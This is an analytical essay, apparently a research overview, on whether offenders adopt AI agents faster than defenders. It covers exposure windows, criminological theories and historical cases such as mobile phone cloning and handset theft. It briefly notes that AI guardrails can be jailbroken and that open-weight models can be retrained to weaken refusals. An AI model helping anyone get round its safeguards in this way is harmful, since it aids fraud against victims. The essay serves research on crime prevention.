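# Do criminals adopt AI agents faster than defenders, and what predicts the gap?

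## What does it mean for criminals to be ahead of defenders?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment account. Companies have so far used agents mostly to write software, but an agent that can fill in forms, send messages and move money is also useful to people who commit fraud or break into computers. Criminals found ways to exploit telephones, email, card payments and cryptocurrency, and defences that worked often came years later. Asking whether the same thing is happening with AI agents requires a definition of "ahead", because people use the word both for adopting a new tool first and for abusing it for a long time without being stopped.

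### What an AI agent does

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot can draft a letter or recommend a share, but a person has to post the letter or buy the share. An agent runs on the same sort of model, which its developers have connected to tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts these tools into those that let the agent read data, those that help it analyse, and those that change things in the outside world, for example by sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

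*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) explains how agents that write software turn a model's text into actions. Developers train the model to produce short commands in a fixed format, such as an instruction to read a certain file, as well as ordinary text. A surrounding program scans the model's output for these commands, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then produces another command, and the loop repeats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the surrounding program a "harness" and describes each turn of the loop as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

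A small firm might ask an agent to chase its unpaid invoices. The agent opens the accounts, lists the customers who are late and writes to one of them, but the message bounces. A simple script would crash or ignore the failure, but the agent receives the bounce notice as part of its next input, searches the firm's files for a newer address and tries again. It continues until it finishes the list, meets a question only the owner can answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes the AI company Anthropic on the same features: feedback from the environment at each step, pauses for human judgement and a stopping condition.

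*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, so requiring full autonomy would leave almost nothing to study. *ASTELD* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model keeps track of its state, makes plans of several steps, calls tools and can act without a person approving each step. This definition excludes chatbots and automation that contains no AI. Offenders have run bots and scripts for decades, so counting those as agents would put criminals ahead before AI agents existed. Wide use of agents that act on the world is recent. Stein estimated from downloads that action tools made up 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

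The companies that run the leading models use training, filters and account checks to refuse or block harmful requests. These protections are called guardrails, and getting around them is called "jailbreaking". An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run. When someone runs their own copy, the developer cannot read logs of its use or close the user's account, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

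### Offenders and defenders

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) cites a useful division of AI-related crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Corrupting the data that a company's model learns from is a crime against AI. If trading programs manipulate a market without being told to, that might be a crime by AI. The race between offenders and defenders is mostly about crimes with AI, where a person uses the system as a tool.

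The people who do so range from hobbyists to organised groups. Hobbyists and beginners gather on open forums and mostly run scripts that others have written. Small fraud businesses make their money from schemes such as romance scams and spam websites. Hughes and colleagues compare them to start-ups and think their hard problems are mundane: administration, customer management, and the cash-out, which is the step that turns stolen data, access or credit into money the offender can spend. Organised groups operate on a larger scale. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a digest of complaints from the public, criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour, and Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025.

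State hackers are a separate category from ordinary criminals because they spy and sabotage for a government, have research budgets, and seldom need to make a profit. Their use of an agent in an intrusion may well show when misuse began, but it is weak evidence about when an ordinary fraudster will find agents worth the trouble.

Many of these groups trade with one another. Hughes and colleagues write that in the 1980s and early 1990s, a tiny population of fairly skilled people built their own tools. A market in tools followed, but the tools were hard to use, and sellers ended up providing customer support. In time, it paid better to rent out the tool and the support together. The result was cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which specialists rent criminal tools and services to less skilled offenders. One group sells access to computers it has already broken into, and another rents out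 a network of infected machines. Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, compare buying these services to ordering from a menu. So a single specialist who learns to use an agent well could pass the benefit on to hundreds of customers who have never used one, and the number of offenders using agents could stay low long after agents had become part of routine crime.

Defenders are everyone whose work reduces the crime: technology makers, security teams, banks, phone networks, platforms, police and regulators. Most of them never chase an offender. Many can block offences at a control point, a place many offences must pass through, such as a bank, phone network or AI provider. Defenders often start late because their measures are retrofits, protections added after a product is already in wide use.

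### Two gaps and four dates

The adoption gap is the difference between when offenders and defenders start using the same tool routinely. The exposure window is how long routine abuse continues without an effective defence. The adoption gap does not determine the length of the exposure window, though people often treat it as if it did. Imagine that fraudsters start using agents to hold thousands of conversations with victims at once. A bank could respond with its own agents that look for suspicious payments, or it could hold every large payment to a new recipient for a day, which requires no AI. If the delay reduces fraud, the exposure window closes even though the bank has adopted no agents and the adoption gap has not narrowed. Losses could also keep rising even if every security team used agents.

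Measuring exposure requires distinguishing four dates. First misuse is the date when an offender first uses the technology for crime. Routine misuse begins when offenders use it as an ordinary part of their work rather than as an experiment. First defence is the date when someone introduces a measure against the misuse, whether or not it works. Effective defence is the date when a measure demonstrably reduces the crime. The misuse lag runs from the technology's public release to routine misuse, and the defence lag runs from release to effective defence. The exposure window is the defence lag minus the misuse lag.

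Take an invented technology that goes on sale in month 0. An offender first misuses it in month 6 and misuse becomes routine in month 24. Defenders bring in a countermeasure in month 30, which disappoints, and in month 72 a better one finally brings the crime down. The misuse lag is 24 months, the defence lag is 72, and the exposure window is 72 − 24 = 48 months. Other pairs of dates make a different story out of the same events:

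| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Routine misuse (24) | First defence (30) | 6 |
| First misuse (6) | First defence (30) | 24 |
| Routine misuse (24) | Effective defence (72) | 48 |
| First misuse (6) | Effective defence (72) | 66 |

An industry body that wanted to show a prompt response would say the delay was six months, while a campaigner would say 66 months, and both would have their dates right. The shorter figure is based on a countermeasure that did not work, and the longer one includes 18 months in which the abuse was a curiosity. Defenders took up the technology routinely in month 18, six months before offenders did, but the public was still exposed for four years.

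The window is zero or negative if an effective defence is in place by the time misuse becomes routine. For a young technology, the window is still open, so its full length is unknown. In month 40 of the example, an observer would know that the window had lasted 16 months so far, but not that it would last another 32.

The choice of release date also calls for caution. It doesn't affect the exposure window, because both lags start from it and it cancels out, but it can change the misuse lag a great deal. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous part of the web, for words to do with AI. The earliest mention in the money laundering community came in February 2025, 27 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the delay in the community on banks was 18 months. Measured from November 2024, when Stein's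 record of agent tools begins, the laundering lag drops to three months. In the hacking community the earliest mention dates from April 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT, which would make the lag negative, though mentions there rose from 0.2 a month to 19.1 after the release. All these dates show when people talked about AI, which they may do before using it, after using it, or without using it at all.

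### Where the dates come from

Nobody keeps a register of first and routine misuse. Researchers infer the dates from records that other people made for other reasons.

Forum posts are valuable evidence because offenders wrote them for each other. Hughes and colleagues used an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, but it covers only places that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and people who talk only in private. Some of the posts are about news stories. A lack of posts is even harder to interpret. Sundriyal and colleagues could not tell whether AI is nearly absent from discussion in the laundering and banking communities because its use there is limited, because adoption is delayed, or because people avoid discussing such work in semi-public places. A decline in posts is also ambiguous. Hughes and colleagues saw threads about automating articles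 with AI decline after an early peak, and took this as a sign that the method had succeeded and people no longer needed to ask about it. They suggest looking for a secondary market, because guides and paid services usually appear on the forums when a technique catches on, and sellers have to advertise.

Advertisements for AI tools don't prove that criminals use them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment, states that underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for attacks. Hughes and colleagues also saw such advertisements, but found very little discussion of whether the tools were useful to the people who obtained them.

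Incident reports are accounts that AI companies and security firms publish of attacks they have detected. A good report can establish the latest date by which a type of misuse must have begun. Reports are much less useful for studying routine misuse, because the companies generally don't share the underlying data and, as Hughes and colleagues point out, there are clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Hilt and McArdle, for example, forecast autonomous criminal enterprises, illustrate the danger with systems that Trend Micro built itself, and recommend Trend Micro's products, while conceding that most cybercriminals are still experimenting with rudimentary AI. Incident reports can also understate misuse, because a developer sees only what happens on its own service and can't observe an offender who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

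Victims see the message or the video call, not the software behind it. The FBI logged 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams with a reported AI link accounted for $632 million, against more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the FBI takes the difference to show that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if most of those scams used no AI. The FBI's AI label covers both cloned voices and chat generators, so the figures cannot isolate agents. The FBI's comparison tables for victims over 60 also mark the label as not captured in 2023 and 2024, so the data cannot show a trend.

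Most fraud never appears in complaint data. *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), from the UK's Office for National Statistics, estimates from household interviews that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. The national reporting service received 348,944 reports directly, roughly one for every thirteen estimated frauds. Reports that came through UK Finance, an industry body, rose by 79% in that year, mainly because its members engaged more with the system, while the survey estimate rose by 11%. Someone who used the reports to date the failure of a defence could therefore mistake a change in reporting for that failure. The interviews cover only households, so fraud against businesses shows up only in the complaint and industry data, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* points out.

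Data on defenders' adoption of AI usually come from company surveys. A firm that says it uses AI may mean a pilot project, one team's subscription or daily use across the business, and Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate chatbots from agents. Figures on failed adoption are no more reliable. Hughes and colleagues cite a much-publicised MIT study that found a 95% failure rate for business adoptions of generative AI, but report that critics have faulted its methods, conflicts of interest and misleading conclusions. Stein's download counts don't rely on firms' own reports, but he could not observe whether anyone used the tools after downloading them.

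These weaknesses matter most when someone measures the gap by subtracting one adoption date from another. Comparing forum posts with survey answers will tend to date criminals' adoption too late and defenders' too early, because criminals have reason to keep quiet about what works and companies have reason to sound up to date. If vendors' incident reports replace the forum posts, criminals' adoption may well be dated too early, since an isolated experiment can be mistaken for routine use. A gap of a few months in either direction could easily come from the records alone.

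## Why are some technologies exploited quickly and others slowly?

Rough dates can be enough to distinguish a technology that criminals adopted within a year or two from one they ignored for decades. Older explanations for such differences come from research on burglary and theft and treat crime as a response to easy targets. More recent research treats cybercrime as a business that has to cover its costs, which leads to different expectations about how soon misuse becomes routine.

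### Easy targets

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory and used it to explain a steep rise in burglary in the United States. In this theory, a theft needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. A guardian is seldom a police officer. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) gives the examples of a doorman, a neighbour and a co-worker, who put thieves off simply by being there.

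Routine activity theory takes the supply of offenders as given, so crime can rise because there are more targets or fewer people guarding them. Both happened in the 1960s and 1970s. Transistors and plastics made household goods lighter, and more homes were empty during the day because more women took full-time jobs. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. Two long trends can line up by coincidence, but the mechanism is plausible because lighter televisions are easier to carry away.

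If the theory is right, routine misuse should begin as soon as a technology puts enough unguarded targets within reach. Offenders don't have to invent anything. Misuse should begin even sooner online because, as Ekblom pointed out in *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), telecommunications let offenders act without being where the target is.

Clarke's *Hot Products* (1999) describes more exactly what makes a target suitable. Thieves concentrate on a few kinds of goods. Among new cars in the United States in 1993–95, theft claims were twenty times higher for the models with the worst record than for those with the best. The goods thieves favour are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to resell), which Clarke abbreviates as CRAVED. He suspected that disposability might determine how much of a product thieves take. Burglars rarely take food processors, for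 example, even though they are light electrical goods, perhaps because they are hard to sell.

*Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods* tested the list on 7,468 products in 204 American supermarkets. Theft rates were higher for products that were more concealable, valuable, enjoyable and disposable, as Clarke expected, but also for those that were less available. Theft may have caused this scarcity, if shops kept fewer of the products that thieves liked. The data cover a single year, so they can't show how long a new product takes to become a target.

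CRAVED implies that the speed of misuse could depend on how easily offenders can turn what they steal into money. A copied list of passwords is easy to take and hide, but it is useless to a thief who can't find a buyer. Two technologies with the same number of unguarded users could therefore have very different misuse lags.

### The life of a product and the crime harvest

Felson and Clarke divide the life of a mass-produced product into four stages. In the innovation stage, it is expensive, awkward and useful to few people, so thieves leave it alone. The first home video players, for example, were hardly worth stealing because local shops had few films to play on them. In the growth stage, the product becomes cheaper, lighter and easier to use, more people want one, and thefts accelerate. In the mass market stage, theft is endemic. By the saturation stage, most people who want the product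 own it, its price has dropped, and thefts decline. Pocket calculators had reached this stage by 1998, and Felson and Clarke expected laptops to follow, but cars showed little sign of doing so.

On this view, how soon criminals exploit a product depends on how fast it sells. A product that stays in the innovation stage for fifteen years should go about fifteen years before it is misused, while one that sells millions of units within months should be misused almost immediately. Crime should follow the diffusion curve economists use to describe a product's spread, until the market nears saturation.

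The decline at the end depends on the product being the thing stolen. Thieves have little reason to steal a calculator that costs a few dollars, but a cheap and universal email service gives a fraudster more people to write to. Ekblom mentions that cordless drills helped thieves break into the cash boxes of public telephones. Lower drill prices would only have helped these thieves, because they wanted the drill as a tool. AI agents are also mostly tools for criminals, so saturation gives no reason to expect their misuse to fade.

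Clarke credits the criminologist Ken Pease with the phrase "crime harvest" for the wave of crime that a new product sometimes brings. Ekblom describes the usual sequence, in which a maker sells a product with little protection, offenders discover it, crime rises, and a retrofit eventually brings crime down. Clarke and Newman trace the practice of changing products to frustrate thieves back to at least the end of the 17th century, when mints milled the edges of silver coins to stop people from clipping them.

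Retrofitted security tends to come late because designers think about customers rather than thieves, and because victims and taxpayers bear much of the cost of crime. Even a business that loses its own money may tolerate the crime. Ekblom describes the old shop, where staff served customers from behind a counter, as close to perfect crime prevention. Supermarkets replaced it and shoplifting rose, but sales were high enough that owners could tolerate the losses for a while before they turned to store detectives and electronic tags. He considers telephone sales a rare exception, because they seemed not to take off until they had credible protection.

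A retrofit then has to reach the products already in use. Ekblom put the half-life of the British car stock at ten years. At that rate, if every new car had a perfect lock from today, half the cars on the road would still have the old lock after ten years, and a quarter after twenty. He also thought retrofits were never as efficient as protection designed in from the start, because earlier design decisions limit what an engineer can add. Software is easier to fix after sale, and Ekblom recommended it as the model for other products. The harvest account therefore predicts a long defence lag wherever the maker doesn't bear the losses from crime or can't easily modify the product after sale.

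### Moves and countermoves

The harvest sequence ends with the retrofit, but offenders can respond to that too. Car makers introduced remote locks that sent the same code each time, thieves learned to copy the code, and the makers switched to codes that changed after every use. Ekblom found a similar contest in Victorian times, when the American bank burglar George Bliss bought new combination locks as they came on the market, studied them and invented a small hidden device that revealed the combination.

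Ekblom compares these contests to the evolution of predators and prey. Each can settle into an equilibrium, where defenders can't reduce crime further at a cost they will accept and offenders can't increase it at a risk they will accept, but new technology keeps upsetting the balance. He concludes that every preventive measure eventually becomes obsolete, and that designers can only aim for measures that last longer. Defence lag doesn't measure how long a defence lasts. A defence that halves a crime for eighteen months would have the same lag as one that halves it for twenty years if both arrived on the same date.

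The speed of each round depends on how knowledge spreads. A few skilled offenders do the research, and many amateurs copy the result. Standard products make copying easier, because once one thief can open a mass-produced lock, others soon learn how. But the maker of standard software can send a correction to every copy. Ekblom thought that information technology probably favoured neither side in the long run. He also conceded that little was known about how offenders develop new methods or pass them on, so the theory includes no estimate of how long a round lasts.

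McQuade's *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security* focuses on what the police know. A "new" crime uses technology in a radically different way, and few investigators understand it. As other offenders copy it with small variations, it becomes an "adaptive" crime, which existing laws partly cover. Eventually it becomes an "ordinary" crime that police routinely recognise, record and prosecute. Prosecutors had difficulty with the person who wrote the first internet worm, a program that spread by itself between computers in 1988, because the American law on computer abuse was so new.

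McQuade calls the rise and decline of such a crime a technology crime wave and gives a formula for its magnitude:

M = (C × I × D) / (R × U)

C is the complexity of the crime, I is its intensity (the harm done and the public outrage), and D is its diffusion across places. R and U are how well the authorities recognise and understand it. If recognition and understanding both doubled and nothing else changed, the wave would be a quarter of the size. The formula is better as a list of influences than as a measurement. There is no agreed unit for outrage or understanding, and McQuade defines complexity by whether investigators can explain the crime to one another, so C and U partly measure the same thing. He acknowledges that collecting the data would be extremely challenging.

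On his account, defenders take a long time to respond to anything that investigators find hard to explain. He measures this delay from when the new crime emerges to when countermeasures are developed, and he treats legislation as the sign that they have been. Legislation is a poor sign here, because a legislature can ban a crime without reducing it.

McQuade better explains when offenders adopt new technology. He argues that successful criminals are reluctant to change a method that works, and that better enforcement pushes the clever ones towards new technology. A fraudster with a profitable telephone script may have no interest in AI agents until a phone network blocks the calls. If he is right, the timing of adoption would depend more on pressure from defenders than on the release of new tools.

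### Cybercrime as a start-up

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Their framework has six parts: the infrastructure that lets a crime start, the barriers that keep newcomers out, how the crime can grow, the bottlenecks that slow its growth, why defenders are ineffective, and the point at which growth stops. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they add that criminals lack finance. A gang that writes malicious software (malware) can't raise venture capital, or sell shares when it succeeds, so it has to pay for new products out of profits. They compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". One reader replied that most businesses used to start that way, and that rented servers now make it cheap to start again after the police seize the old ones.

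Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can be followed through all six parts. The preconditions are that people keep files they can't do without on connected computers, and that they can pay a stranger abroad in a way no bank will reverse. Cryptocurrency met the second. The barrier to entry is the skill needed to write software that locks files reliably and unlocks them after payment. That barrier fell when specialists began to sell finished products. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, found that two ready-made ransomware packages were prominent among the malware on sale in anonymous online markets.

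Ransomware gangs grew more by changing whom they targeted than by changing their software. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, count the move from individual victims to companies as one of the few real novelties of recent years, and see it as a change in how the crime was organised. Attacking larger victims took larger teams. Lusthaus (2025) describes DarkSide, which attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and REvil, which attacked the software firm Kaseya the same year, as highly professional networks. The bottlenecks are the jobs that still take people's time after the files are locked. Van Wegberg and colleagues include "customer service" and cashing out among the steps in extortion.

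Defenders were weak partly because they neglected basic precautions. Collier and Clayton cite a 2011 British government statement that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that basic good practice would have avoided. When companies did improve their backups, gangs began to copy sensitive data before locking it, so that they could still threaten victims who could restore their files. Saturation is the hardest factor to assess. Only a limited number of companies can pay a large ransom, and gangs compete for them. Successful attacks also attract attention. Lusthaus notes that the Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya attacks held the attention of the highest levels of government.

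The framework explains long delays more easily than opportunity theories do, because one missing part can hold up a crime when the others are ready. Suppose a new criminal scheme has an independent 70% chance of getting past each of the first five parts (an invented figure). Its chance of getting past all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so most schemes would fail even though each part was fairly easy to get past. Many of the survivors would have to wait for someone else to supply a payment system or a market.

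### What criminals can buy from one another

Cybercrime-as-a-service should speed up exploitation, because newcomers can rent whatever they lack. How much it helps depends on what is for sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues studied this using transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something rather than make it themselves. Strangers can easily trade a standard product, because any seller's version will do. Work tailored to one customer requires trust, so gangs do it themselves or buy it in small invitation-only markets.

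They then examined eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, with about 44,000 relevant listings and more than 564,000 transactions. Most of the parts that criminal businesses need were on sale, but the range within each part was narrow. The main exception was cash-out, a broad category that includes stolen card details, bank logins and currency exchange. Using buyers' feedback as a stand-in for sales, they counted about 259,000 sales of criminal supplies, of which 236,566 (91%) were for cash-out. Malware had 2,446 sales, and botnets, which are networks of infected computers, had 968.

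Sales were small for what people often call an industry. Van Wegberg and colleagues estimated that sales of criminal supplies totaled at least $8 million over the whole period, and fewer than a tenth of the sellers took 80% of the money. The three best-selling groups of guides brought in $2.4 million, compared with $31,000 for the three best-selling groups of malware. Someone who buys a guide still has to do the work, so these sales are better evidence that people wanted to start than that they had found someone to do the job for them.

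Telephone scammers mainly need people who can talk victims into paying, but sellers in these markets offered phone lines, stolen accounts and lists of numbers. Persuasive conversation was hard to sell as a standard product because someone had to hold each conversation. An AI agent that could hold these conversations would fill that gap.

The totals are certainly too low. For AlphaBay, the largest of the eight markets, American prosecutors put deposits at about $450 million, roughly twice the sales the researchers could observe, although the researchers thought that figure a slight overestimate. The study also left out subscription services, forums and most trade in languages other than English. These omissions make the total revenue uncertain, but they would have to lean heavily toward malware to change the finding that cash-out brought in more.

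Research on people involved in cybercrime also suggests slow change. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, argues that the hacker underground, known for excitement and technical skill, has become an industrialised economy with shared infrastructure. Collier and Clayton think that only a tiny number of people have the skills and support to invent new attacks, and that the underlying technologies and weaknesses had changed little in the previous decade. They describe a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied a gift voucher website, bought search adverts to put his copy above the real one and took £6,000 in a week. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton considered it run-of-the-mill.

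One explanation for exaggerated accounts of criminals' sophistication is incentives. A company that has lost its customers' data, for example, would rather blame a brilliant attacker than its own neglect. The share of American frauds that courts judged sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013, which one legal scholar attributed to courts applying a lower standard rather than to cleverer fraud.

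Collier and Clayton also observe that laundering money through cryptocurrency or using a botnet would have taken technical skill ten or twenty years earlier, whereas beginners now do both routinely. These methods therefore took a decade or more to spread from experts to novices. But both papers came out before ChatGPT, and a tool that explains or performs the technical steps might speed that up. Clayton and Collier also helped write *Silicon den*, so their work on boring cybercrime is not an independent test of the business account. The market data come from a different team and are better evidence for it.

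### What would separate the theories

Opportunity theorists and researchers who study cybercrime as a business can both cite cases that fit their theories. Thieves began targeting video players and mobile phones soon after they became popular, and ransomware took off once several things it depended on were in place. These examples prove little about technologies in general, because researchers chose them after the crime had become a problem. Felson and Clarke themselves say that many new products never become targets, because they have no mass market or are too difficult to use. For a fair test, researchers would need to list technologies when they are released and follow all of them, including the ones criminals ignore.

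| Observation | If opportunity sets the pace | If the business sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected targets multiply but offenders have no good cash-out | Crime rises with the number of targets | Crime stays rare |
| A new cash-out opens while the number and protection of targets stay the same | Crime changes little | Crime rises quickly |
| Researchers follow every popular, poorly protected technology from its release | Most suffer routine misuse within a few years | Few do, and often after a long wait |
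| An offender shows publicly that a new method works | Routine misuse follows soon | Routine misuse follows only if the method fits a working trade |

Clarke's view falls partly in each column. He emphasizes disposability, which in effect means that theft requires a way to turn stolen goods into money, and he would expect a new resale market to increase theft. The business account differs more sharply from the simpler idea that crime rises with the number of unguarded targets.

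Part of the disagreement can be explained by what offenders already have, since they exploit a technology sooner when nearly everything else the crime requires is in place. A burglar who switches from radios to video players can use the same van and the same buyer, so theft follows quickly once there are enough players to steal. The cordless drill also spread fast among telephone-box thieves because it improved one step of a crime that was already profitable. The first ransomware gangs, by contrast, had to find ways to collect payments and deal with victims. AI agents should therefore become routine soonest in frauds that already have victims, staff and a way to cash out, and much later in any crime that needs a new business built around it.

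Such a pattern would favour the business account but not settle the question, because established frauds also have the most exposed victims. A better test would be an event that changes only offenders' ability to cash out. The police seizure of a laundering service comes close, because potential victims remain as exposed as before and offenders keep their agents. If agent-assisted fraud then dropped sharply and stayed down until a replacement service appeared, the number of easy targets could not have been what was limiting this fraud. A bank's decision to delay suspicious payments would not separate the two theories, because the bank is acting as a guardian and both predict less fraud.

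## How long did phone and email crime run ahead of the defences?

Phones and email are old enough that the whole sequence can be dated, from public release to a defence that worked. Each technology brought several crimes, and some lasted much longer than others even when the same companies could have stopped them. The records are rarely detailed enough to date events more precisely than by year.

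### Cloned phones

Commercial mobile phone service began in the United States in 1983. An analogue handset identified itself by broadcasting the customer's phone number and its own serial number, and the network billed the customer they belonged to. Someone who copied both numbers into another handset had a clone whose calls were billed to the victim.

An earlier, cruder fraud against the carriers, the companies that run the networks, was called "tumbling". RCR Wireless' *The Crime Defined*, a trade-press glossary, describes how an altered phone presented a different serial number on each call and so looked like a new or visiting customer. Carriers ended tumbling by checking the numbers before connecting a call. A cloned phone passed this check because its numbers belonged to a paying customer.

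Phone cloning became significant in 1990, according to testimony by Thomas Wheeler, head of the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), in the House Judiciary Committee's *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997). Amateurs started it, but by 1997 it was a trade with its own suppliers, and a hobbyists' magazine carried full-page advertisements for the equipment. In West Palm Beach, Secret Service agents arrested a man who sold international calls on stolen accounts around the clock. They seized about 26,000 account numbers, which his partners had collected in New York and sent him daily by express mail. He could easily turn the stolen numbers into money because callers paid him directly. Drug dealers also wanted cloned phones because police found them hard to trace.

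The loss estimates come from the newspaper The Spokesman-Review; Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff's academic study *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (2001); the hearing; the House Judiciary Committee's later report, *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998); and two trade articles by Gregson, *Fraud Shows First Decline* (1998) and *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (1999). Most of the figures cover all fraud against carriers, not only cloning.

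| Year | Estimated loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $500 million | The Spokesman-Review |
| 1995 | about $800 million | Clarke and colleagues |
| 1996 | $650 million | Secret Service, at the hearing |
| 1996 | $710 million | House Judiciary Committee |
| 1996 | $840 million | AirTouch, a carrier, in Gregson |
| 1998 | $450 million | AirTouch, in Gregson |
| 1998 | about $150 million | CTIA, in Gregson |

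The two figures for 1998 differ by a factor of three, but both are well below every figure for 1996. CTIA put its own 1996 total at more than $800 million, so the fall was about 80%. AirTouch's fraud manager spoke of a 62% fall, which matches the drop in losses from 4% to 1.5% of revenue. In dollars, his figures fell by only 46%, because the industry was growing.

The industry's first response was prompt: it set up a fraud task force in 1990. Its early tools, however, mostly detected clones already in use. Profiling software compared each call with the customer's habits and raised an alarm if, for example, the same phone called from New York and Miami twenty minutes apart. It usually caught a clone within a day or two, which left criminals plenty of time to sell calls. Carriers also introduced personal codes and questioned customers who called from outside their home area.

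The measures that prevented cloning came later. In authentication, the network sends the phone a random number, and the phone combines it with a secret key to compute a reply. The network does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and refuses the call if the answers differ. An eavesdropper can't reuse the reply because the next call uses a different number, and the key is never transmitted. But authentication needed new handsets, and after these had been on the market for two years, only about 30% of the phones in use could support it. Radio fingerprinting, which the military had developed, covered many of the others. It recognises small peculiarities in each transmitter's signal, so carriers could install it on the network without changing old phones. Wheeler reported that fingerprinting had cut cloning by up to 80% in some large cities.

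Fraud then moved to smaller markets, which a Secret Service agent compared to criminals crossing the street to a bank with weaker security. Some small carriers had little reason to adopt the large carriers' defences. A CTIA official asked Gregson why a carrier would buy $10,000 of equipment to fix a $2,000 problem. Big-city customers were exposed too, because clones of their phones still worked in unprotected towns.

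Clarke and colleagues concluded that technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated cloning and tumbling by the end of the 1990s, and that there was little sign offenders had moved to other phone fraud. The first conclusion is well supported. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 105–172* (April 1998) made it easier to convict people who possessed cloning equipment, but losses were already falling by then, so the law can't have started the decline. Cheaper airtime may have made the fall in dollar losses look larger, but it can hardly explain a fall of 80% in two years.

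The claim about displacement is weaker. By 1998 half the remaining losses came from subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false name and never pays. Carriers struggled to tell this from ordinary bad debt, and one fraud manager had heard that about a third of bad debt was really fraud. Carriers could therefore have missed part of a shift from cloning to false accounts. Offenders later returned to hijacking phone numbers, through SIM-swap fraud, once the numbers could help them get into bank accounts.

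Phone cloning had a misuse lag of 7 years, from release in 1983 to routine misuse in 1990. The defence lag was 14 years, counting defence as effective from 1997, when the large cities had working prevention and the industry expected its first fall in losses. The exposure window between routine misuse and effective defence was therefore 7 years, or 8 if it is measured to the clear national fall in losses in 1998.

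### Stolen handsets

Digital phones were much harder to clone but easy to resell. The customer's account sits on a removable SIM card, so a thief can throw the card away and sell a working phone. Mobile service reached the British public in 1985. Ten years later, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1995) described a rapidly growing crime wave that cost £100–200 million a year, with criminals using stolen phones as currency. That estimate includes cloning, and some thieves wanted handsets only to clone them. *Anticipating Mobile Phone 'Smart Wallet' Crime* (Farrell and Whitehead, 2008) also dates the wave of phone theft from the mid-1990s.

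The obvious defence was to make stolen phones useless. Every handset has a 15-digit identity number, separate from the SIM card, and sends it to the network when switched on. A network can refuse service to any handset whose number is on a list of stolen phones, and an international database has combined the networks' lists every day since 1996. If every network took part, a stolen phone would not work on any of them.

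*Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) explains why theft continued regardless. By 2012 only eight countries had all their networks connected to the database, and another 16 had some. Thieves could ship a blocked phone to a country where it would still work. Victims without insurance had little reason to report a theft, and unreported phones stayed off the list. Dealers also learned to reprogram a handset with the identity of a legitimate one. Britain outlawed this in 2002, but by a 2008 estimate at least 5% of the phones in use there had false identities.

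In 2006 the British networks promised to block at least 80% of stolen handsets and to share the details within 48 hours. The industry evaluated its own performance and declared success, but Farrell wanted an independent study with a transparent method. So blocking as a defence dates from 1996, but there is no convincing date for when it reduced theft.

Mailley (2011), in *The Prevention of Mobile Phone Theft*, asked 40 thieves how far 23 phone designs would put them off. The designs that reduced resale value deterred them most. People who had never stolen a phone underrated the importance of resale value and overrated security features, which suggests that a designer's intuition is a poor guide to what will stop a thief.

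The same industry had beaten cloning in seven years. Carriers lost money on cloned calls, whereas owners bore the cost of stolen handsets and the industry could even profit from the thefts. Farrell points out that the maker sells a replacement, while the network may collect call charges from both the old phone and the new one. He recalls that networks once objected to blocking because it would take call-centre staff extra seconds. Clarke and Newman list profit from the crime among the reasons manufacturers resist changing their products.

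Officials in New York, San Francisco and London began publicly pressing phone makers in 2013. That September Apple introduced Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account. A thief can erase the phone, but during setup it contacts Apple's servers, which won't activate it without the owner's password. The check doesn't depend on the local network, so it still works if the phone is exported. Google and Samsung added similar locks over the next two years. From July 2015, California required new smartphones to have such a lock on by default. This mattered because an optional lock protects only the people who turn it on, and thieves can't tell which phones are locked.

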